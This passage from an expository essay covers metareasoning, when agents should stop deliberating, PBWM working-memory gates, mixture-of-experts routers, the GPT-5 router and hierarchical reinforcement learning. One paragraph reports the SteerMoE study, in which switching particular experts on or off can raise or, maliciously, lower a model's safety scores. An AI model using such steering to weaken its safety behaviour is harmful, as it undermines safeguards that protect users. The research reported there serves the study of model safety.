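If the calculation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1, it is worth making. If it reduces the payoff by 0.3, the agent would do better to investigate B every time without calculating whether it should. But somebody had to work out this table to discover that. If the agent did so itself and lost 0.2, it would lose more than the 0.15 it could gain by making the 0.1 calculation instead of always investigating. To avoid that mistake, it would first have to estimate whether the table was worth working out, and making the estimate would also reduce its payoff.

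In this example, the stakes shrink from level to level, but the effort required need not. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* that higher-level problems usually take rapidly increasing effort to solve, while the benefit of solving them soon falls off. That's a good reason for a designer to stop after a level or two. It doesn't give the agent a way to find the right level, because whether another level is worth the effort is one more estimate that the agent must either calculate or take on trust.

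### Looking one step ahead

Russell and Wefald's practical answer was to approximate. The module evaluates one computation at a time, assumes that the system will act immediately afterwards, and subtracts a fixed penalty for time. It doesn't evaluate whether its own calculation is worthwhile, so the chain ends in a fixed rule.

This works well when the calculation takes much less time than the computations it controls. If a chess program spends a microsecond estimating whether a move is worth a millisecond of analysis, the estimate adds only 0.1% to the analysis time, so the program doesn't need to decide whether to make it.

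However, looking one step ahead can stop an agent too soon. Suppose A is still worth 10, but B's value is now the sum of two parts, each worth 1 or 6 with equal chance. Working out either part subtracts 0.2 from the agent's net value. Even if the first part turns out to be 6, B's expected value rises only to 6 + 3.5 = 9.5, still less than A's. One computation therefore can't change the decision, so its value under the formula is −0.2 and the agent takes A.

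A better plan is to work out one part, and the second only if the first is 6. Both parts are 6 a quarter of the time, and B then beats A by 2, so the expected gain is 0.5. Working out each part subtracts 0.2, and the second is needed only half the time, so the expected deduction is 0.3 and the plan is worth 0.2. A module that looked two steps ahead would find this plan but could miss a similar three-step plan. The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps, so someone still has to decide how far ahead the module should look.

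### Lipman's hierarchy

Lipman, an economist, asked whether the series of levels ever converges. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, which determines the answer, but doesn't know whether it is prime. Lipman represents this as uncertainty between two worlds, one of which is logically impossible, and treats computation as the process of ruling worlds out.

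The agent now has more options than the two payments. It could test the number on a calculator, for instance. It may not know whether the calculator can handle 500 digits, so it could also buy a book of algorithms first. Lipman builds up the full set of options as follows:

1. Start with the actions and the agent's uncertainty about them.
2. Add every procedure for reducing that uncertainty. A procedure says what to compute first and, for each possible result, whether to act or compute something else.
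3. Add the agent's uncertainty about those procedures, including what they cost.
4. Add every procedure for reducing this larger uncertainty, and go back to step 3.

The hierarchy has settled if another round adds nothing new. Lipman looks for a set of options *D* and a description *S* of all the agent's uncertainty about *D*, such that *D* = *D*(*S*), where *D*(*S*) is the set of actions plus every procedure for reducing *S*. The theorist works through the hierarchy, and the agent just takes whichever option in the final set looks best to it.

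The hierarchy does not usually settle even after all the finite levels. A procedure that runs a computation about level 1, then one about level 2, and so on without end belongs to no finite level, but it becomes available once all the finite levels are in place. Lipman therefore treats the whole infinite series as a starting point for further levels. Each procedure can branch in only a limited number of ways, so the hierarchy eventually settles at a stage where combining computations from earlier levels produces no new procedures.

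The proof has two main conditions:

- **Each computation can draw on only a limited number of aspects of the agent's uncertainty.** The limit can be infinite, but there must be one. Otherwise there would be at least as many computations as there are sets of possible worlds, which is always more than the number of worlds. The description of the uncertainty could then never catch up with the options.
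- **Adding options doesn't change how the agent sees the existing ones.** Lipman thinks this is reasonable because the theorist adds them, and the agent has been looking at the same situation all along.

The ordinary infinite sequence is enough under stronger conditions: each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and the number of steps is limited. A digital computer with a deadline seems to meet all three conditions, so the part of the construction that goes beyond this sequence probably doesn't matter for machines.

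Lipman's result lets a theorist say, without contradiction or an endless series of further choices, that an agent with limited reasoning picks the procedure it considers best. But the proof shows only that a suitable set of options exists, not how to construct it, so an engineer can't turn it into a stopping rule. It also takes the agent's view of its options as given, however mistaken, and Lipman points out that this view can depend on trivial details. In a list of 45,000 strategies, an agent will probably notice that the second is better than the first, but may not notice this if the better one is in row 20,000. The problem of choosing well has moved to the agent's first impressions, and the model doesn't explain where good first impressions come from. It also leaves some uncertainty in place, because no procedure in the final set can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

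### What would make it rational to stop?

The philosopher Holly Smith asked a more basic question in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide* (1991), "Is There a Regress Problem?" A regress arises if every rational decision requires an earlier rational decision, but Ryle pointed out that people often act intelligently without reflecting first. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Lin tries to explain what makes it rational to stop at some finite point, a problem that remains even if we drop the requirement.

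Jon Elster's answer, which Thorstad discusses, is to stop at some level and settle for an option that is good enough. For example, someone booking a hotel room might take the first one under $150 within five miles of the conference. Thorstad objects that an agent who acts without further thought has no guarantee of a satisfactory result. The method also needs a standard for "good enough", an order for considering the options, and a way to adjust the standard if nothing meets it. People often deliberate about all of these, so the regress can start again.

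Thorstad also considers theorems showing that, above some level, further deliberation always leads to the same action. He reports that Philippe Mongin found such a solution only for agents whose deliberation picks the same action whatever the state of the world. These agents ignore their evidence, so the theorem does little to solve the regress. *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* (Trammell, 2021) addresses a similar regress, in which someone is unsure which decision theory is correct, and then unsure which theory to use to choose among them.

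Thorstad proposes judging each level separately. He uses the well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. He argues that they may have been right to trust a quick method, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort, and still wrong to use it on this puzzle and to believe its answer. On this view, how to act, how to deliberate and how to choose a way of deliberating are separate problems. Each can have a solution even if no one has solved the one above, and for a level as high as twelfth-order deliberation, the best solution is probably not to deliberate.

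I find this persuasive as an account of how to assess an agent. Engineers can ask whether a stopping rule is good on average without requiring every action that follows from it to be good. But separating the levels doesn't tell them how to find such a rule.

### Leaving the choice to the designer

Russell and Devika Subramanian moved the search for a good rule out of the agent altogether. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they ask which program a designer should install, given the machine it will run on and the problems it will face. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that fits on the machine would do better on those problems. In symbols, the designer wants

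*l*\* = argmax V(*l*, *M*, *E*), taken over all programs *l* that machine *M* can run,

where V is the expected utility of running *l* on *M* in environment *E*. The time that a program spends thinking about its own thinking lowers its score like any other delay. If a crude fixed rule beats careful metareasoning on a given machine, the crude rule is the right one to install. The agent doesn't have to know this, or decide anything about it.

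Exact bounded optimality is hard to achieve, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker, asymptotic version. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as the best program on the original machine. This tolerance makes some stopping problems much easier. Suppose a planner's running time must be set in advance, but the deadline is unknown. Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 that an agent can handle this without estimating the value of thinking longer. It runs the planner for 1 second, then starts again with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and keeps the latest finished plan. If the deadline comes after 14 seconds, the 8-second run is still unfinished and the agent uses the 4-second plan. In general, the last finished run took more than a quarter of the time available, so a machine four times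 as fast would make up for not knowing the deadline.

Searching for the best program takes effort, so the problem of deciding when to stop has moved from the agent to the designer. This is still an improvement, because the designer can work before the deadline matters and use one result in millions of decisions. But the designer has to know what problems the agent will face. Russell and Subramanian show how to generate bounded-optimal configurations efficiently for one class of architectures, and only begin to discuss how an agent might learn them from experience.

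### Learning when to think harder

Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths developed an account of that kind of learning in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017). They propose that people learn to predict how well each mental strategy will work, and how long it will take, from easily seen features of the problem. In one experiment, people learned two ways of sorting a list, one that is quick when the list is short or nearly in order and another that is better for long, jumbled lists. They could then choose a method based on the list's length and how jumbled it was, without trying both.

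The prediction takes little computation because most of the work happened earlier, during learning. *Learning how to reason and deciding when to decide* similarly proposes that people switch from intuition to deliberate thought when a learned, intuitive process detects the need for it. In both accounts, a learned response ends the chain. That response should work on problems that resemble past ones, but an unfamiliar problem can look easy when it isn't, and the learner may have no feature that distinguishes it from an easy one.

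Psychologists explain how hard people try using the expected value of control, a measure closely related to the value of computation. It is the payoff a person can expect from a given kind and intensity of mental control, minus the cost of exerting that control. Suppose success at a task is worth 10. A person succeeds 30% of the time with no effort, 60% with moderate effort and 90% with strong effort, and these levels of effort cost 0, 1 and 5. The expected values are then 3, 5 and 4, so moderate effort is best. If success is worth 20 instead, they are 6, 11 and 13, so strong effort is best.

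Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, apply the theory to their own experiment. People learned to associate symbols with red or yellow lemonade, and to earn each drink by pressing a key. Seeing a drink's symbol made them press its key more. The experimenters then made one drink taste bad. When people had to drink their earnings straight after each block of the test, the bad drink's symbol no longer had this effect. When they could take the drinks away in bottles, the effect disappeared in the first block but returned in the second. The theory can explain the difference, since resisting the symbol is worth more effort when the bad taste is imminent, but Eder and Dignath acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

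They also claim that the theory avoids the question of what controls the controller. A gradual accumulation of evidence can select the control signal with the highest value without an inner agent, much as it can select between a carrot and a packet of crisps. This is a good reply to the explanatory regress, but the theory is less complete on the decision regress. Its cost term covers exerting control, which costs more as the signal becomes more intense, but doesn't cover working out the value of each candidate signal. The theory assumes that the brain makes these calculations continuously, without first deciding whether they are worth making. The calculations also need estimates of payoffs and probabilities, which must be learned.

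### How long reasoning models think

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and one of the possible tokens ends the thinking. At each step, the network assigns that token a probability, as it does for any other. The model therefore learns when to stop without needing a separate module to make that decision, or a further decision about whether to make it.

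Developers can easily train a model to misjudge how much to deliberate. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model described in January 2025, by rewarding correct answers in the right format. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Longer thinking helped on hard mathematics, but the reward included no penalty for length to discourage it on easy questions. Xingyu Chen and colleagues found an extreme case in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, published at the end of 2024. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the model QwQ-32B-Preview worked out 13 solutions in a row.

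Other tests suggest that models can also stop too early. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the token that ended their model's thinking with the word "Wait", which made the model continue. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%. This is weak evidence, because the gain amounts to only two of the competition's 30 problems.

Researchers at Apple varied difficulty more systematically in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of discs between pegs, and added discs to make it harder. The models thought for longer at first, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they thought for less time, although they had plenty of tokens left.

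A good module would give up early on a hopeless problem, because the value of a computation depends on how much it could improve the result. Showing that a model stopped too early therefore requires showing that more thinking would have helped. In a reply to "The Illusion of Thinking", Alex Lawsen argued that some of the paper's puzzles were hopeless: certain river-crossing problems had no solution, and the longest Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write out. With 15 discs, the shortest solution has 32,767 moves.

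More thinking can also make an agent's choices worse. In the formula for the value of a computation, an agent that updates its beliefs correctly never expects to choose worse after learning more, so it can lose only the time and computation it uses to think. But in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues gave language models simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, and some models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. A stopping rule for such a model has to allow for the risk that further reasoning will replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

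All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. The training problem is not specific to those models. A developer can subtract a penalty for each token from the reward, which brings back the cost term in Russell and Wefald's formula. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token loses 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The model can then learn to write more for hard problems than for easy ones, but the developer has to set the penalty, and one that suits trivia questions would be too high for a medical diagnosis. In *L1* (2025), Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck instead trained a model to keep to a length stated in the prompt, which leaves the choice to the user.

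## Gates and routers that learn what to let through

A reasoning model can learn when to stop thinking because training rewards correct answers and can penalise long ones, so nobody has to write the stopping rule. The same method can replace other parts of an executive that designers once wrote by hand. The designer builds a gate or a router with adjustable settings, scores what the whole system produces, and lets training find settings that score well. No inner agent has to know in advance what to let through. But somebody still has to supply the score, and the training method has to assign credit for it among many earlier choices.

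### A gate with no gatekeeper

Working memory is the small store of information that a person keeps active during a task, such as a phone number while dialling. It has to take in new information quickly and protect what it already holds from distractions. A gate can do both by opening to let new information replace old and closing to keep the store as it is.

Something then has to determine when the gate opens. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly complained in *Banishing the Homunculus* (2006) that accounts of executive function often amounted to a homunculus at this point. They gave two ways to avoid one. The designer can build in the knowledge of when to update the memory, or the model can learn it, as their model PBWM ("prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia working memory") does. O'Reilly and Frank presented PBWM in *Making working memory work* (2006) as an attempt to "deconstruct this homunculus".

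One of their tests was the 1-2-AX task. Digits and letters appear one at a time, and the player presses the right-hand key when a character completes a target pair and the left-hand key otherwise. The target is A followed by X if a 1 has appeared more recently than a 2, and B followed by Y if the 2 was more recent. Other characters, such as C or 3, are distractions.

PBWM stores items in "stripes", groups of simulated neurons in the prefrontal cortex that can keep firing after the input has gone. Each stripe has its own gate in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that also help to start movements. In each gate, "Go" units compete with "NoGo" units. Suppose the input is 1, C, A, X:

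1. The 1 arrives and every stripe briefly registers it. In one stripe, the Go units win. This releases a brake on a circuit that keeps the stripe active, so the stripe holds on to the 1.
2. The C arrives. The Go units don't win in any stripe, so the C fades and the 1 remains.
3. The A arrives, and a different stripe opens and stores it.
4. The X arrives. Together with the stored 1 and A, it produces a Go signal for the right-hand key.

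If the next character is a 2, the first stripe has to open again while the others stay shut, which is why each stripe needs its own gate. A gate only compares the strength of two signals, so it contains no agent that understands the task. Training has to set the connection strengths that determine whether the gate opens at the right time.

### Rewarding a decision made several steps ago

The reward comes after the key press, but the press was correct partly because the model had stored the 1 several characters earlier. The training method therefore has to solve the credit assignment problem, which means determining which earlier decisions and which stripes helped.

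PBWM's gates learn from surprise. A simulated dopamine signal equals the reward received minus the reward expected:

δ = *r* − *V*

If the reward is 1 and the model expected 0.2, δ is 0.8 and the Go connections become much stronger. Once the model expects 0.95, another success gives a δ of only 0.05 and changes little. A mistake now gives a δ of −0.95, which strengthens the NoGo connections.

In the 2006 version, the model gradually learned to produce the dopamine signal as soon as the gate opened and let a useful item into memory. This required another part of the model to learn which memory contents predicted reward. LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model*, a textbook chapter by the model's developers, calls this approach "much more complex and error-prone" than its replacement. In the later version, each Go signal leaves a tag on the connections that produced it, and when the outcome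 arrives, the dopamine signal strengthens or weakens every tagged connection. This is simpler but less discriminating, because a stripe that merely happened to open at the right times also gets credit, which the textbook compares to superstition.

The model learned the 1-2-AX task by trial and error, without any hand-written rule about what to store. O'Reilly and Frank reported that it compared favourably with standard networks trained by backpropagation, a method that traces an error back through a network to find how much each connection contributed. This is good evidence that a gate can learn from rewards what to store, but it doesn't show that the gate needs brain-like circuitry. The LSTM, a 1997 network, also has learned gates for storing and releasing information, as Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly describe in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, and it can learn the 1-2-AX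 task.

An experiment with an earlier, simpler gate gives more direct evidence that gating helps. Nicolas Rougier and colleagues trained networks on several tasks, such as naming an object's colour or comparing two sizes. They trained each task on only some of the objects, around 30% in one example, then tested it on objects the network had met only in other tasks. Only the network with both a prefrontal store and a working gate had significant success with these new combinations of task and object.

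Studies of patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, also provide some evidence for PBWM. Its account of dopamine predicts that these patients will learn more from bad outcomes when off their medication and more from good outcomes when on it. Hazy and colleagues report that experiments found this pattern. However, the patients were learning to choose between options, so the result supports the learning rule more than the claim that the rule trains a gate on memory.

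### Learning from instructions

Most people can do the 1-2-AX task after hearing the rules and practising a few times, whereas PBWM needs many rewarded attempts. Hazy and colleagues acknowledge that where people get the ability to control themselves sensibly in a new task may be the greatest mystery in the field. They suggest that people build up a repertoire of simple operations during childhood and recombine them when given instructions, but in 2006 this was mostly a plan for further research.

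*Cognitive Control*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, is more optimistic. It argues that these circuits can implement control "without a homunculus to set them up in just the right way", and that models can apply what a gate has learned to new tasks. The claim holds for tasks that give the gate enough rewards to learn from. But someone who has just heard the rules of a new game hasn't earned any rewards in it, so something else must set the gates for the first round.

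One version of PBWM, built as a single network for many tasks, had an input that could tell it directly whether to store, ignore or recall an item. This helps the network perform the task, but whoever writes the input then makes some of the gate's decisions. Learning from a single example also remains difficult. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (van Gils, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the weaknesses of networks with many adjustable connections, and proposes combining such networks with a system for handling discrete symbols.

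### More slots, but no better recall

A larger memory makes the credit assignment problem harder. Soni and Frank (2024), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, showed PBWM networks two to four coloured bars, each at a different angle. The networks then received one of the angles and had to reproduce that bar's colour, with a larger reward for a closer answer.

Some of the networks could also "chunk", or merge a new colour with a similar one already in memory. Two shades of green can then share a stripe and leave another free for red, with some loss of precision. With two stripes and four colours, these networks guessed less often than those that couldn't chunk.

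This advantage mostly persisted even with extra stripes, which should have removed it. Networks with eight stripes and no chunking recalled the exact colour no more often than chunking networks with two. When asked for one colour, the eight-stripe networks opened an average of 2.53 stripes and blended their contents, while the two-stripe networks opened 1.08. Nearly right answers earned a reward, which strengthened every gate that had opened beforehand, including those that had let in the wrong colours.

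The comparison is somewhat biased toward chunking because it leaves out trials where a network gave no answer. These made up about 24% of trials for the two-stripe chunking networks and 12% for the eight-stripe ones. Still, the number of stripes opened is strong evidence that the eight-stripe networks had trouble learning to manage their memory, since they had more than enough room.

Punishment caused a different problem in networks with two stripes and no chunking. When they had to remember three or four colours, they sometimes left a stripe empty, which Soni and Frank compare to giving up. They inevitably failed when asked about a colour they had no room for, and the negative signal weakened gates that had correctly stored the others.

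The chunking networks did learn when to chunk. Soni and Frank measured each gate's learned preference for storing as

(Go − NoGo) / (Go + NoGo),

where the terms are the total strengths of its two sets of connections, and negative results count as zero. If Go totals 6 and NoGo totals 4, the preference is 0.2. As the number of colours rose, the networks came to prefer the stripe that received merged colours. But the researchers had built the layer that does the merging and connected it to that stripe, so training only had to discover when to use it.

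### From gates to experts

A network doesn't necessarily need a separate gate. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) describes training ordinary transformers on a working-memory task designed for models such as PBWM. A transformer attaches a "key" to each item in its input and later uses "queries" to find items with matching keys. During training, the keys came to control which items the network would consider, like a gate into memory. Queries can act as a gate out of memory.

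Many large language models also have a built-in router. In a mixture-of-experts network, some layers contain many small sub-networks called experts, and the router sends each token to only a few of them. This reduces the computation needed to run a very large network. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) but uses only about 37 billion for each token. In most of its layers, the router picks 8 experts out of 256, and one further expert processes every token.

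With four experts, routing could work as follows:

1. The router multiplies the numbers that represent the token by its own learned weights, which gives each expert a score. Suppose the scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0.
2. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03.
3. The router keeps the *k* highest and ignores the rest. If *k* is 2, only the first two experts run.
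4. The layer adds their outputs together, weighted by their probabilities. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.73 and 0.27.

The router also learns through step 4. If the first expert's output helps predict the next token more than the second's, training raises the first expert's score for similar tokens. But the third and fourth experts produced no output, so the router gets no information about whether they would have done better.

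This can make early luck permanent. An expert that starts out slightly better gets more tokens, so it receives more training, improves faster and gets even more tokens. Noam Shazeer and colleagues described this in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), where the router tended to settle on the same few experts and leave the rest almost unused. Soni and Frank saw something similar in PBWM, where a network that happened to earn a reward for using one stripe might put everything there, overwriting the stripe's contents while another stayed empty.

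### Paying the router to spread the work

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use. William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer used a simple version in *Switch Transformers* (2021), where each token goes to only one expert. For *N* experts, the balancing term is

*N* × Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. The table shows the result for four experts.

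| Use of the experts | Shares of tokens | Average probabilities | Balancing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 1 |
| One favourite | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.72 |
| One takes everything | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |

The formula multiplies the share of tokens by the probabilities, though they measure much the same thing, because training can directly adjust only the probabilities. These change smoothly, while the share of tokens is based on a count and jumps when a token switches expert. Multiplying the two makes the pressure on each expert's probability proportional to its share of the tokens. In the middle row, the pressure on the favourite is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, compared with 0.4 for each of the others. Fedus and colleagues multiplied the whole term by 0.01 before adding it to the prediction error, so that balancing wouldn't outweigh predicting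 text.

The term doesn't measure what any expert is good at. A router that picked experts at random would get the best possible score of 1. Learned choices may have added little in early systems. In *Hash Layers for Large Sparse Models* (2021), Stephen Roller and colleagues replaced the router with a fixed table that assigns each word in the vocabulary to an expert, and reported that this matched or beat Switch-style routing. Their models were small by current standards, so the result may not hold for newer ones, but it suggests that much of the early benefit came from having many experts in regular use.

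Designers also have to decide how evenly to use the experts, since equal use is only a means to better predictions. DeepSeek-V3 mostly replaces the balancing penalty with an adjustable bonus, which it adds to each expert's score when choosing experts. After each training step, it lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bonus doesn't affect how much weight a chosen expert's output gets. This interferes less with learning than the penalty does, but the rule is still written by hand, with a hand-set step size, and DeepSeek-V3 keeps a very small balancing penalty.

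### What the experts specialise in

When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in January 2024, the router seemed to select sub-networks, called "experts", more by syntax, such as the indentation in computer code, than by subject. Mistral found no obvious pattern of one expert handling chemistry and another handling law, although the name suggests this kind of specialization.

The balancing term may have been partly responsible. Zihan Qiu and colleagues pointed out in *Demons in the Detail* (2025) that developers often calculate it over only a few passages at a time. If those passages are all computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code evenly across the experts, so none can specialise in it. When the researchers calculated balance over a much larger and more varied batch, the experts specialised more by subject and the models predicted text better. This is unusually good evidence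 because the researchers changed the balancing method and observed the effect, instead of only looking for patterns in a finished model.

Other studies find that routers respond to meaning and to language. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), Matthew Olson and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that shared a word. The router's choices of expert overlapped more when the word had the same sense in both sentences. Lucas Bandarkar and colleagues reported in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) that early and late layers route text differently depending on its language, while the middle layers tend to send the same content to the same experts in any language.

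*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) is more sceptical. It describes a "standing committee", a small group of experts that gets most of the routing weight whatever the subject and seems to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning. Experts that are used less handle more specialised knowledge. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a router can send most tokens to a common core and still vary the remaining choices by subject, sense or language. So nobody should infer what an expert does from the word "expert", or assume that a router divides work as a human manager would.

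The router's choices can also affect safety. In *SteerMoE* (2025), Mohsen Fayyaz and colleagues identified experts that were more active during particular behaviours, then switched them on or off without retraining the model. This raised safety scores by up to 20%, but malicious use of the same method lowered them by up to 41%. A router trained only to predict text and spread the load across experts may therefore control behaviour that neither objective covers.

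### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 with a router that chose between whole models. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, described a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. The router chose based on the conversation's type and complexity, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions of the models took over when a user reached a usage limit.

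OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. It didn't say how it weighted these signals against each other or against the cost of running the slower reasoning model. The router must account for cost somehow, because one that only maximised quality would send nearly everything to that model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a Reddit question session on 8 August that GPT-5's automatic router had been out of action for part of the previous day, its first, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He added that OpenAI was adjusting the point at which the router switched models, and would make it clearer which model was answering. When one component decides which model each user gets, its failure can look like a failure of the models even if nothing is wrong with them.

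OpenAI changed the arrangement several times over the following months:

- **August 2025.** Altman announced a menu with "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", so users could overrule the router.
- **September 2025.** In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI said that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model whichever model the user had chosen.
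- **November 2025.** GPT-5.1 kept the router, but its fast model could now decide for itself to think before answering some questions.
- **December 2025.** *Wired* reported in *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* that people on the free and cheapest paid plans would get the fast model by default and would have to select the reasoning model themselves.

The router seems to have changed what people used. Altman said in August that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. More people were getting the slower model, but the figures don't measure whether they were getting it for the right questions. *Wired* reported, citing an unnamed source, that the router had reduced the number of daily users. If so, the router could have improved the answers and still hurt the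 business, perhaps because people disliked waiting.

### When the score is easier than the choice

Training a gate or router makes real progress when scoring the result is easier than making the choice, because the designer can then score outcomes without having the ability the gate or router is supposed to learn. In the 1-2-AX task, a few lines of code can check every key press without specifying what to store or when. Feedback is even easier to get for a language model's router, because the text already contains the next word to compare with the model's prediction.

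The GPT-5 router had a harder task. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, and using the reasoning model subtracts 0.1 for its delay and expense. On an easy question, the reasoning model might raise the chance of a good answer from 90% to 92%, which isn't enough to justify using it. On a hard question, it might raise the chance from 40% to 80%, which is. Training the router to tell these questions apart requires knowing how both models would have done, but a user normally sees only one answer. A mixture-of-experts router has the same gap in its feedback when an expert doesn't run.

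Routers can be trained partly on measured correctness. Checking whether a program passes its tests is much easier than predicting which model could write it. But for advice about a worrying symptom or a family dispute, judging whether the quick answer was good enough may take as much skill as deciding whether to think longer. Users' reactions are a poor substitute, because someone who gets a confident wrong answer has no reason to switch models. In these cases, training mostly moves the problem to the people who provide the training signal.

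Credit assignment also gets harder as the delay grows, which is a particular problem for managers that learn from reward to set subgoals for other modules. A router that makes one choice per message has a short delay. A company can greatly improve the router's feedback by running both models on a sample of messages and asking specialists to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each sampled message requires two answers and some expert time, but the router can apply what it learns to millions of other messages, as long as they resemble the graded ones.

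## Managers that set subgoals in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Credit assignment is especially hard when the agent has to take hundreds of actions before it earns any reward. One response is to split the agent into a manager, which is a kind of executive, and a worker. The manager picks a subgoal or skill every so often, and the worker chooses the individual actions that carry it out. Both learn from reward. The manager makes far fewer decisions than the whole agent does, but it needs good subgoals to choose from.

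### Two levels in four rooms

Many of these designs use a unit called an option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option has three parts, as Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) explain in *The Option-Critic Architecture*:

- **An initiation set**, the states in which the agent may start the option.
- **A policy**, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option is running.
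- **A termination function**, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

For example, "go to the north doorway" might start anywhere in the two rooms beside that doorway, move the agent towards it, and end with probability 1 at the doorway and 0 everywhere else.

Bacon and colleagues tested their agent in a small grid of four rooms joined by four doorways. The agent can move up, down, left or right, but a third of its moves fail and put it in a random neighbouring cell. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Suppose a designer supplies one option for each doorway and gives the worker a separate reward of 1 for reaching the doorway the manager picked. The agent starts in the top-left corner, seven moves from the north doorway, and the goal is in the east doorway, seven moves further on.

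1. The manager's input is the agent's position. It picks "north doorway".
2. Before each move, the worker's input is the agent's position and the chosen doorway. One move fails and takes the agent a cell further away, so it arrives after nine moves. The worker earns 1 and the manager earns nothing.
3. The option ends, and the manager picks "east doorway".
4. The worker gets there in seven moves and earns another 1. This doorway is also the goal, so the manager earns 1.

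The worker made 16 decisions and the manager made two. In the simplest learning methods, each episode passes credit back by one decision. If the agent kept repeating this route, the manager's first choice would get credit in the second episode, whereas the first move of an agent without a manager would get none until the sixteenth. However, the designer made this possible by seeing from the map that doorways are useful places to go.

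### Four ways to divide the reward

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed an early version of this approach, feudal reinforcement learning, in 1992. Each level sets a goal for the level below without specifying how to reach it, and the lower levels never receive the task's reward. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to neural networks. Bacon and colleagues' option-critic design has no explicit subgoals. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presented HIRO, which uses targets that a person could read. In all four designs the top level learns from the task's reward, but the designs differ in what the top level chooses and what the lower levels are rewarded for.

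| Design | What the manager chooses | What earns the worker a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Feudal learning | An explicit subgoal | Reaching the subgoal |
| FeUdal Networks | A direction in a learned space | The task, plus a bonus for moving in that direction |
| Option-critic | One of a fixed number of options | The task |
| HIRO | A change in the agent's position and posture | Getting close to the target |

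In FeUdal Networks, the manager's goal is a direction of change over about ten steps. Training turns the goal towards the direction the agent actually moved if those steps turn out better than expected, and away from it if they turn out worse. The worker's bonus is the cosine of the angle between the goal and the actual movement, so it ranges from 1 for moving exactly as directed to −1 for moving the opposite way.

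The system did well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to avoid traps and fetch a key before scoring. It solved the first room in under 200 million steps, while a network without a manager needed more than 300 million. Two of its learned subgoals roughly matched a ladder and a key that other researchers had picked by hand as subgoals. These results are encouraging evidence that a manager can discover subgoals, though the learning curves average only the best five of 100 runs for each method. The network without a manager did better on some other games, including Breakout and Alien.

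HIRO's manager sets goals as desired changes in the observed state, so HIRO doesn't have to learn a space of goals. If the goal is for a robot to move 3 metres east and 4 metres north, the target is 5 metres away. If the robot then moves 1 metre east, the remaining distance is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 metres, and the worker's reward is −4.5. The worker can learn from this reward even before the agent has received any reward for the task itself.

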